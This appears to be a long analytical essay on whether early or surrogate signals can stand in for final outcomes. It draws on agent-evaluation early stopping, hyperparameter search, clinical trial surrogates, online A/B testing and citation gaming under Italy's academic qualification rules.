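Predictions of failure were right only 85% of the time, but 25 of the 52 mistakes came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose test runs are all labelled as successes. This may be a fault in the data. Without that model, the figure is 92%.

The program predicted success in 235 of GPT-5 mini's runs, but only 78% of those predictions were right. Counting the 51 or so wrong ones as successes would have raised the model's resolve rate by about ten percentage points, before any offset from wrong predictions of failure. The program remained overconfident about this model when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and the thresholds. It was also overconfident when predicting failure for Claude Opus 4.6, though that result is based on only 41 predictions.

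Cao found no sign of large differences between agents in general. The problem seems to be limited to a few agents, but a developer with a new one does not know in advance whether it is among them.

*DynSTEER* (2026) adds the objection that classifiers like these cannot explain why a run fails. This matters more to a developer who wants to fix the agent than to someone who only wants a score, because the stopped run may end before the most useful error appears. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and full runs for published results. EarlyEval also needs a stock of finished runs, so it cannot help with a new benchmark.

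### Why the leaderboards agree

Rankings with early stopping correlated with rankings from full runs at ρ = 0.959 to 0.994. Shi and colleagues used predictions of both success and failure for SWE-bench Verified, but only predictions of failure for the other two benchmarks.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the agreement between the two rankings is automatic. As in the TerminalBench ranking described earlier, most runs (65% to 89%, depending on the test) continued to their natural end and so had the same result in both rankings.

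The agents also differ widely, which makes them easy to rank. Suppose their true resolve rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and early stopping adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The correlation is

15/√(15² + 2²) = 0.99.

If a developer compares versions of one agent whose true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 2-point error gives a correlation of 2/√(2² + 2²) = 0.71. Similar versions may share some of this error, which would cancel in the comparison, but the leaderboard correlations do not show how much of it they share.

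Early stopping affected the three leading agents on TerminalBench unequally, even though all of them used Claude Opus 4.5, with different software around it. In the test with new models, it lowered the resolve rate by 3.6 points for Terminus-2, 1.2 for Claude Code and 4.6 for OpenHands. The gap between Claude Code and OpenHands therefore changed by 3.4 points, more than many improvements a developer might want to detect. Two of the three agents changed places in the ranking, although ρ over all 37 agents was 0.959.

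One Toolathlon figure is also wrong or loosely rounded. The results list 70% of its 22 agents as keeping their exact rank, but 15 agents would be 68% and 16 would be 73%. The same row has the same ρ (0.994) and the same 70% as one of the TerminalBench tests, so it may contain a copying error.

### Stopping training runs

Developers face a similar decision when they train models. They try many values for settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, and want to drop the bad ones early. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommend a method called *successive halving*. The developer trains all the candidates briefly, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest until one is left. Every round uses the same total amount of training, so the remaining candidates train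 for longer each time.

With 16 candidates and 640 hours of computing time, each of the four rounds gets 160 hours:

| Round | Candidates | Extra hours each | Total hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

Training all 16 candidates for 150 hours would take 2,400 hours. The method instead drops any candidate ranked ninth or lower after ten hours, even one that would have been the best after 150. The first-round ranking does not need to be precise, because a candidate in sixth place can still win.

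Jamieson and Talwalkar show when the early ranking of candidates will match the final one. They compare candidates by loss, a measure of error on data held back from training, and each candidate's loss settles towards a final value. If two candidates have final losses of 2.00 and 2.10, their order cannot change once both losses are within 0.05 of their final values. But nobody knows in advance how quickly a loss will settle, so a developer can never rule out a candidate with certainty.

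In the experiments, successive halving was usually much faster than dividing the time equally. It reached the same low error more than ten times as fast in one task and two to eight times as fast in another. The models were small by today's standards. The developer also still has to choose between trying many candidates briefly and trying a few for longer.

*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids that choice by running several schedules. If the longest allowed run is 81 units of training, the first schedule starts 81 candidates with one unit each and keeps the best third after every round. The last schedule trains five candidates for the full 81 units. Those five finish regardless of their early results, which helps keep settings that start slowly from being dropped. In the paper's tests, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular alternatives.

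### Whether early rankings last

Some settings make a model look worse at first because their benefits come later. Developers often raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it near the end (decay). *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) compares rankings of warmup lengths before and after decay in a model with 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The rankings mostly stayed the same, but where they changed, longer warmups moved up. Comparing warmups before decay would therefore tend to favour ones that are too short.

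*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns of the same problem with optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. One optimizer may progress faster at first while another does better later, so the survey recommends comparing them at several end points, including the planned full length.

Early rankings can also become less reliable after a period of predicting the final ranking well. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) studies a later stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It reports that the correlation between early and final rankings fluctuated in several cases, so it uses early scores to decide which settings get more training instead of fixing one stopping point for all of them. It also found that the setting with the lowest loss was far from the best on benchmarks at every model size. More training would not solve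 that problem, because loss is only a proxy for benchmark scores.

### Small models as a preview of large ones

Developers can also shorten a test by training a smaller model. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) checked how well this works for choosing training data. They trained models on 25 collections of text, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts. For each pair of collections, they asked whether the one with the higher average score on ten multiple-choice tests at a small size also had the higher average at 1 billion parameters.

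Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better collection of training text in about 80% of the 300 pairs, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.6. Larger models were also trained on more text, so a small run needs only about 2% of the computing of a large one. A developer could try all 25 collections at the small size with little more than half the computing of one large run. For the same amount of computing, stopping a larger model early worked about as well as finishing a smaller one.

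The results depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of science questions, comparisons were reliable with 1/100,000 of the computing used for the full-size run. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they were hardly better than chance until the full-size models were already in training. A test predicts well when the score differences between collections are large compared with those that arise by chance between repeated runs.

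Small models solve almost none of the problems on some programming tests, so their scores are of little use for judging which collection of training data is better. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured how much probability the models assigned to the correct answer, which raised the share of correct comparisons from near chance to about 80%. This did not help with common mathematics tests.

A ranking at one size cannot show whether one collection will overtake another at a larger size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of projecting trends from several sizes, but none did better than the simple ranking for the same amount of compute. Some of the 20% of predictions that were wrong may also be due to luck in the large runs. For some collections, the scores of repeated runs had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

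In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every collection, whereas in practice a developer would adjust the settings to the chosen data. In one of their comparisons, a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order of two collections at the same model size.

The study compared 23 collections, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each. When the small models were trained at ordinary learning rates, the correlation (ρ) between their rankings and those of the larger models was below 0.75. At much lower learning rates, it was above 0.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than 22% of pairs would be in the wrong order at ordinary rates and fewer than 12% at the lower rates.

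A model trained at a very low learning rate learns little, so it performs poorly. But the low rate also reduces the effect of the settings, so the remaining differences depend more on the data. A run with a worse interim result can therefore be more informative. The largest models in both studies had about 1 billion parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about the much larger models that companies now train.

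### Correcting predictions with audited runs

An evaluator can measure the error in a set of predictions by choosing some runs at random and letting them finish. These are *audited runs*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine them with predictions for the other runs, without assuming anything about how the predictor works. The simplest version is

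estimate = average prediction for unaudited runs + average of (outcome - prediction) for audited runs.

Suppose 1,000 runs have an average predicted success rate of 0.42. The evaluator audits 100 of them, which had an average prediction of 0.41, and finds that 35 succeeded. The predictions for the audited runs were too high by 0.41 - 0.35 = 0.06, so the corrected estimate is 0.42 - 0.06 = 0.36. Strictly, the first average should cover only the 900 unaudited runs, but here that only changes the estimate from 0.360 to 0.361.

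The audited runs alone give an estimate of 0.35, which is also unbiased. The predictions are useful because they can reduce the uncertainty. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a more general formula, with a weight λ for how much to rely on them:

estimate = λ × (average prediction for unaudited runs) + average of (outcome - λ × prediction) for audited runs.

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the audited outcomes, and with λ = 1 it is the simple version. It is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. The next table gives the 95% margin of error for the example, assuming the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.4.

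| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Audited runs only | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9.3 points | 6.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.4 | 9.3 points | 9.9 points | 8.6 points |

Good predictions make 100 audited runs as informative as about 230 without predictions. When the predictions are weak, relying on them fully is worse than ignoring them, and even giving them the best possible weight helps only a little.

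With a program like EarlyEval, only the stopped runs need an audit, because the others already have a real result. For GPT-5 mini, finishing 50 of the 235 runs stopped as successes would have uncovered about 11 failures on average. That rate implies about 51 wrong predictions across all 235, enough to reveal the ten-point error, give or take about five points. Finishing the 50 runs would have used about a fifth of the steps saved by stopping all 235.

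The evaluator should choose the audited runs at random and settle on the predictor before the audit. The correction can be wrong if the evaluator finishes only the runs that take the fewest resources, or uses the same audited outcomes both to retrain the predictor and to check it. Small audits also work badly when success is rare. If 1% of runs succeed, more than a third of 100-run audits will contain no successes.

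An audit corrects the average but does not identify which unaudited predictions are wrong. To compare agents, an evaluator needs enough audited runs for each one. Pooling ten agents would have spread GPT-5 mini's error over all of them, leaving its score too high and lowering the scores of agents that the program had judged correctly. Telling whether a change has improved an agent is even harder, because the change may also alter the predictor's errors.

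A developer could run the same kind of audit on the candidates that successive halving drops. But an audit takes as long as a full run, which is acceptable if a run lasts three hours and the aim is to save money. To audit a prediction of citations after eight years, the evaluator would have to wait eight years or rely on older papers, where the errors may differ from those on current papers.

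## When an early signal can show that a change helps

A developer who rewrites an agent's prompt or replaces its model wants to know whether the change improves the final outcome. If the developer judges the change by an early signal instead of the outcome, that signal is a *surrogate*. A signal that correlated highly with the outcome in past runs can still be a poor surrogate, because the correlation may come from something the change does not affect, such as the quality of the agent's decisions. A change that raises the signal in some other way may not improve the outcome, and may make it worse.

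### A misleading improvement

Suppose five simulated companies each spend $100,000 on research before day 100 and earn $200,000 from it by the end. A developer then tells the agent to skip the research and runs the same five companies again. Each company's early cash rises by the $100,000 saved, and its final cash falls by $100,000. The table gives cash in units of $100,000.

| Company | Day 100, with research | End, with research | Day 100, no research | End, no research |
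|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The change raises average early cash and lowers average final cash, even though the two have a correlation of 1 within each set of five runs and 0.78 over all ten. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. In the old runs, final cash is always $300,000 more than early cash. A developer who relied on that relation would expect final cash in the new runs to average $700,000, but it averages $500,000.

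The signal fails here because the change also affects the outcome through lost research revenue, which the signal leaves out. A signal can mislead even without such a side effect. Suppose the developer lends each of the old companies $100,000 on day 99 and takes it back on day 101. Based on the old runs, we would expect the higher balance on day 100 to lead to an extra $100,000 at the end, but final cash stays the same. Early and final cash were correlated because good management raised both, and a loan does not improve management. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes both problems and warns that ignoring a shared cause leads to overestimates of long-term effects.

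### Prentice's criterion

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules out the paradox in the research example. Let S be the signal, Y the outcome, and W a label that is 1 for runs with the change and 0 for runs without it. The condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

This means that once the evaluator knows a run's signal, learning whether the run had the change does not help predict its outcome. The companies above fail this test, because those with $300,000 on day 100 finish with $600,000 if they did research and $400,000 if they did not.

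Prentice had medical trials in mind, so he stated the condition for a hazard rate λ, the rate at which patients reach an outcome such as death at time t:

λ(t | S(t), W) = λ(t | S(t)).

*Informed decision‐making* describes a standard under which a test of whether a treatment affects the signal must also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. The signal must therefore predict the outcome, and any effect on the signal must change the average outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* adds that a signal that meets these criteria for one treatment may fail them for another.

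The criterion is hard to use because checking it requires final outcomes for runs with and without the change, and a surrogate is meant to avoid the wait for those outcomes. A signal that meets the criterion may still not be a cause of the outcome, since, as *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out, the criterion does not account for factors that affect both. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criterion as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

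### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Patients who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress the extra beats prevent deaths.

According to Veeva, which keeps a database of clinical trials, 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the entry criteria as a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried up to three drugs on each patient. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, for whom a drug had already succeeded on the early signal, went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo.

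In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for those drugs after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Death from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrest survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). In the final count reported by Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

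The drugs suppressed extra beats, which did predict sudden death. The most likely explanation is that the drugs also harmed the heart in some way that a count of extra beats does not measure, just as the day-100 balance does not measure lost research. But the trial included only patients who had recently had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied its result to people with quite different heart conditions.

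### Two levels of correlation in cancer trials

Cancer researchers often judge a treatment by *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, because overall survival takes longer to measure. *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy* distinguishes two ways such a substitute measure, or surrogate, can correlate with overall survival. At the patient level, patients whose cancer stays under control longer also live longer. At the trial level, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on overall survival. Judging a new treatment by the surrogate mainly requires the trial-level correlation.

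*Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* tested a surrogate for overall survival in prostate cancer trials, at both the patient level and the trial level. The surrogate was the time until the patient died or a blood test showed that the cancer had returned. At the patient level, Kendall's τ between this time and overall survival was 0.59 to 0.69 in three groups of trials. At the trial level, effects on the surrogate accounted for 56% of the variation in effects on survival, too little to meet the study's standard for a strong surrogate. When the surrogate did not count deaths from other causes, the share fell to 16%. Much of the agreement therefore probably came from counting the same deaths in both the surrogate and the outcome.

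A 2026 review, *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer*, covers treatments that target individual tumours in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. In the 18 randomised trials that reported both measures, effects on progression-free survival and overall survival had a correlation of 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.91. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes a German health institute's standard, under which a surrogate is highly reliable if the whole interval is above 0.85 and invalid if the whole interval is below 0.70. The interval in the 2026 review meets neither condition, so by that standard the reliability of progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival is uncertain. The review also estimates that a treatment would have to cut the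 rate of cancer growth or death by about 21% before it could be expected to extend life.

Most cancer surrogates seem to be weaker predictors than this one. *Recurrence-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* cites a large review by Haslam and colleagues, in which most surrogates had a low or modest correlation with overall survival. Yet decisions often rely on surrogates without such evidence. NICE advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, and *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* found that a selection of its cancer appraisals gave a measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogates.

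### Combining several signals

One remedy is to use more signals, so that fewer effects of a change go unrecorded. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them in three steps:

1. In past data with known outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcome from several early signals and from background facts such as age.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome of each person in the new experiment.
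3. Subtract the average prediction for the group without the change from the average for the group with it.

If the model is linear, the predicted effect is the sum of the change's effect on each signal multiplied by that signal's weight in the past data. Suppose that in past company runs, each extra dollar of cash on day 100 was associated with $1.20 more at the end, and each extra customer with $500 more. A change that costs $50,000 by day 100 but brings in 200 customers has a predicted effect of 1.2 × (-50,000) + 500 × 200 = $40,000, although it would look like a loss if judged by cash alone.

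The method relies on three assumptions. Below, ⊥⊥ means "is independent of", X is the background information, and P indicates whether a person is in the past data or the new experiment.

- *Unconfoundedness*: apart from chance, the two groups differed beforehand only in ways that X records. Random assignment guarantees this.
- *Surrogacy*, W ⊥⊥ Y | S, X: the signals taken together meet Prentice's criterion.
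- *Comparability*, P ⊥⊥ Y | S, X: people with the same signals and background have the same distribution of outcomes in the past data and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues use online advertising to illustrate the value of extra signals. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so clicks alone would exaggerate its effect on sales. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's website would reduce the error.

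An extra signal helps only if it varied in the past data. In the research example, all five old companies spent the same amount on research, so a model fitted to their data could not estimate what research is worth. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a variant for the other problem, in which an unrecorded factor affects both the signals and the outcome.

### The test in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside placed 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. The programme raised the share of quarters in which people had a job by 6.4 percentage points on average. To see whether early data would have revealed this, Athey and colleagues fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places,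 then applied it to employment, earnings and welfare payments from the first quarters in Riverside.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Prediction of the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 4 | 11.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index was close to the nine-year result, while the average effect up to then was almost twice that result. The index was also close for earnings, at $239 a quarter compared with an actual $249. The first six quarters contributed only about 2.0 of the 6.4 points, so the index had to predict most of the effect.

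However, someone without the nine-year result would not have known that six quarters were enough. After one quarter, the index's 95% interval was about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far from the true effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, reports the same problem at online companies. The experts noted that such intervals include statistical error but not the error from a false assumption.

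Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions because the true outcomes were available. With six quarters of signals, they found no clear violation of surrogacy. Comparability failed, since people in Riverside worked slightly less afterwards than people with the same signals elsewhere, by 1.1 points on average. The index may have stayed accurate despite this because a gap that is the same for both groups cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters would have been compatible with any effect from -18.6 to 12.4 points.

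*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success, this time with a company's revenue. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue.

### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

It takes many tests to show how often a surrogate leads to wrong decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed tests at Netflix that compared 1,098 variants of the algorithms that personalise the service with the existing versions. They predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure, and assumed that Netflix would launch a variant if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

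A team using the index would have launched 65% of the variants that qualified for launch on the 63-day data. Of all the variants it launched, 79% would have qualified, and none of the others had a significantly negative effect over 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the two methods led to the same launch decision about 95% of the time. Combined with the error rates, this implies that only about one variant in ten qualified for launch, so a rule that never launched anything would have agreed with the 63-day data about 90% of the time. The error rates are more informative, though they probably make the index look somewhat worse than it is, because the 63-day results are also affected by chance and many disagreements may involve variants close to the threshold for significance. But the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so some agreement is automatic.

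Missing a third of the good variants may be acceptable if short tests let a company try more ideas. The company would need about 1.5 times as many tests to find as many good variants as before, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to four times as many. This reasoning depends on extra tests costing little and on the additional ideas being as good as the first ones.

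The experts at the workshop agreed that a change rarely has opposite effects in the short and long run. They named exceptions, including changes to content quality, aggressive ways of making money from games, and some pricing experiments. Facebook, for example, removed several quality measures from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Sigerson and colleagues caution that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies also tend to stop obviously bad experiments early, so their long-term records contain few of them.

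### Comparing two agents on an early score

Sigerson and colleagues mention that changing a language model or its system prompt poses a similar problem. Suppose a developer wants to compare two versions of a coding agent by their reward after one hour instead of three. Evidence that the one-hour reward predicted the three-hour reward in past runs corresponds to patient-level evidence in cancer research. For trial-level evidence, the developer needs a set of past changes where both the old and new versions ran to the end on the same tasks. The developer can then measure how much each change affected the early reward and the final reward. The early reward is a useful surrogate if the changes that raised it also tended to raise the final reward.

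If the early and final differences come from the same runs, luck that affects both can create a correlation between them. In the random walk described earlier, the difference at halfway has a correlation of 0.71 with the final difference even if none of the changes had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues describe this bias in company experiments. One remedy they list is to split each experiment, taking the early difference from one half of the runs and the final difference from the other. The expected correlation is then zero if the changes do nothing. When there are few runs per version, the split also makes real relationships look weaker, so a low correlation does not prove that the signal is useless.

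The same records can be used to check Prentice's criterion, which requires runs with equal early signals to finish equally well on average, whichever version produced them. The criterion can fail for a new agent, as it did in Cao's test of early stopping. Runs that looked like successes failed much more often for GPT-5 mini than for the other agents overall.

The relation between early and final reward can stop holding when a new tool setup makes the agent faster. Suppose runs of the old version with a reward of 0.40 after an hour finished at 0.55 on average, and those with 0.50 finished at 0.65. Faster tools raise the average one-hour reward from 0.40 to 0.50, but the agent still gets stuck at the same point and finishes at 0.55. The old relation predicts a gain of 0.10 where there is none. A new model can cause the opposite error if it spends the first hour writing tests that only help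 in the third.

Past changes are therefore most useful when they resemble the new one. Experts at the workshop generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same kind, so one built from tests of notifications could badly misjudge a change to a ranking algorithm. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix researchers compared a new early measure with the old one on 123 past tests before the company adopted it. They chose tests similar to those the measure would be used for. A developer of agents could likewise keep separate records for prompt edits, tool changes and new models. The number of past changes also limits how many signals an index can combine, because estimating the weights from experiments alone requires at least as many long experiments as signals.

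A new model may have few comparable changes on record, and the early measure may also have become a target. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, and then sends users a notification every seven days.

The developer can then finish some randomly chosen runs of both versions, like the audited runs described earlier, and compare the prediction errors for the two versions. Suppose the early rewards predict that the new version will score 0.10 higher than the old one. If the finished runs show that the predictions were 0.02 too high for the old version and 0.09 too high for the new one, the corrected gain is 0.10 - (0.09 - 0.02) = 0.03.

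## Selecting and training on an interim signal

Suppose a funder has ten applicants and gives its only grant to the one with the highest early score. If early scores and final outcomes both follow a bell curve, then

expected outcome of the apparent best = r × its expected lead,

where r is the ordinary correlation between score and outcome, and both sides are in standard deviations above the average. The highest of ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the average, on average. At a correlation of 0.3, the funder can therefore expect an outcome of 0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46, compared with 1.54 if the early score were a perfect guide.

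To see why, split the outcome into a part that follows the signal X and a part that has nothing to do with it:

Y = rX + √(1 - r²) × ε.

Choosing the highest X does nothing to ε, which is zero on average, so only rX is left.

| Candidates | Lead of the apparent best | Expected outcome, r = 0.3 | Expected outcome, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
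| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Using a more accurate interim signal can improve the final outcome more than choosing from a larger pool of candidates. If the signal's correlation with the final outcome is 0.7, the highest-scoring of ten candidates does better on average than the highest-scoring of 1,000 when the correlation is 0.3.

The candidate with the highest early score will usually turn out worse than that score suggests, because part of its lead was luck. A funder still does better choosing by the score than choosing at random, and considering more candidates always helps a little.

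That last point holds only if extreme scores still follow the bell curve. Suppose one candidate in 100 has a fault in its record that gives it an enormous score and is unrelated to the outcome. Among ten candidates, the winner has such a fault about 10% of the time, and the expected outcome at r = 0.3 falls only from 0.46 to 0.42. Among 300 candidates, the winner has a fault 95% of the time, and the expected outcome is about 0.04.

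### When people aim at the signal

The formula also assumes that nobody reacts to the selection. Once applicants know that citations decide who gets the grant, they have a reason to collect more, and the correlation among earlier applicants may no longer hold. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually summarized as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target."

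A high citation count can mislead the funder in several ways. One applicant may have been lucky, in which case a second count over the next two years would probably be lower. Another may have moved to a crowded topic where papers are cited sooner. Those citations come from real readers and would show up in the second count too, but they are weaker evidence of valuable work than they were when researchers chose topics for other reasons. A third may cite their own papers whenever they can, or agree with colleagues to cite one another, which raises the count without changing the research or its readership. The funder can subtract self-citations, but exchanged citations are hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

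Adding self-citations harms a ranking only if the number added differs between applicants, as with the companies' investments described earlier. Suppose citation counts without these additions have a correlation of 0.6 with the value of the work. If the added self-citations vary as much between applicants as those counts do, and are unrelated to both the counts and the value, the correlation falls to 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. It falls further if applicants with weaker work add more.

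### Citations and careers in Italy

A 2010 Italian law required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to get a national qualification first. In the sciences, candidates normally had to beat the median of current professors on two of three measures before a committee would consider them. The measures were the number of journal articles, the number of citations (including self-citations) and the h-index (the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each).

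Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for a reaction in national totals. For each country they calculated what they call inwardness,

I = 100 × S/C,

where C is the number of citations to the country's papers and S is the number that come from papers with an author in the same country. Inwardness also rises when colleagues who never write together exchange citations, which a count of personal self-citations would miss. The study covers papers from 2000 to 2016 in the G10, a group of eleven wealthy countries.

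| | Rise in inwardness, 2000–2008 | Rise in inwardness, 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Germany | 1.7 points | 5.5 points |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 points | 4.4 points |
| France | 1.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Average without Italy | 1.2 points | 3.6 points |

The domestic share of Italy's citations rose from 20.6% in 2000 to 30.7% in 2016, moving the country from sixth place to second. If it had followed the average of the other countries after 2008, it would have reached about 26%. Going from 26% to 30.7% by adding only domestic citations would take about 7% more citations in total.

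The rise began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues attribute the early start to how the measure assigns dates. A professor who cited her own 2010 paper in 2013 raised the figure for 2010.

Baccini and colleagues also consider two innocent explanations. The first is international collaboration, which raises inwardness because a citation counts as domestic if the two papers share any country. But collaboration did not increase unusually in Italy, which had the lowest level of collaboration among the European countries at the end of the period. The second is that Italian researchers might have narrowed their interests and so cited their own work more. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but they find it implausible that researchers in most fields would have narrowed their interests at the same time and only in Italy.

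Italy had the largest rise in 23 of 27 fields, which they take as a sign of how widespread the reaction was. However, those fields include economics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities, where the qualification did not depend on citations. A reaction to the qualification rules should be weaker there, so the breadth of the rise is less convincing than it first appears. The rise there may have other explanations, because the database covers the social sciences and the arts and humanities poorly, and a separate national assessment also used citation data.

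Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, raise the same problem and several others. Every American citation to a paper by Italian and American authors counts as domestic for Italy, even if the citing authors have no connection with the paper. Inwardness can rise because foreign citations fall. The study also doesn't adjust statistically for other differences between countries and periods.

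Their own study follows 15,037 Italian science professors and counts a self-citation only when the same person wrote both papers. Average self-citations per publication rose 15%, from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Adjusting for factors such as co-authors, specialisation and the number of earlier papers a professor could cite reduced the rise to 9.5%. The rise appeared in every discipline and at every academic rank, and its size depended on how much a professor stood to gain from the qualification.

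Baccini and colleagues compare Italy with other countries but don't track individuals. Abramo and colleagues do, but they have no foreign comparison, so some of their 9.5% could be part of an international trend. Both studies find a change after the reform, and *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) again finds an unusual trend in Italy and in no other G10 country. *The practice of self-citations* (2019) finds a clearer causal link to the 2012 rules in 10 of 24 disciplines than in the other 14.

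Abramo and colleagues also describe an Italian study that found no significant problem among the most cited scientists. This fits the other results, because those scientists could pass the thresholds without extra citations. Another study described by Abramo and colleagues covered 866 professors and found that the increase was strongest among junior and less-cited researchers. If less-cited researchers tend to do weaker work, this is the pattern that would harm a ranking most.

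It is harder to say how much of the increase was improper, because a researcher who knows that citations count may simply take more care to cite relevant earlier work. Subtracting self-citations would not fully restore the old measure, since Abramo and colleagues cite an estimate that each one leads to about three more citations from other people within five years. None of these studies tests whether citations became a worse guide to research quality, which is the part of Goodhart's law that matters most to a funder.

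### Models that aim for citations

AI developers now use predicted citations as a target for models that propose research. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) used a language model to extract a research goal and an idea from each of about 100,000 computer science papers. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from almost none to 40 or more, and trained one model to predict a paper's class from its goal and idea. A second model then proposed four ideas at a time for the same goal, and the researchers trained it to favour ideas that the first model placed in higher classes.

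The predictor chose the right class 48% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-5 and 20% for guessing. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.756 with the true classes. But the test compared papers on different topics, and some topics attract many more citations than others. Each paper supplied only one idea for its goal, so the test did not measure how well the predictor ranks different ideas for the same goal, which it had to do to train the second model.

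Three OpenAI models rated whether each proposal was impactful compared with the real paper's idea. The share rated impactful by majority vote rose from 31% before training to 52% after. The share rose with all three judges, but it varied widely between them. GPT-5.1 rated 20% of the trained model's ideas impactful, and GPT-4.1 rated 82% impactful.

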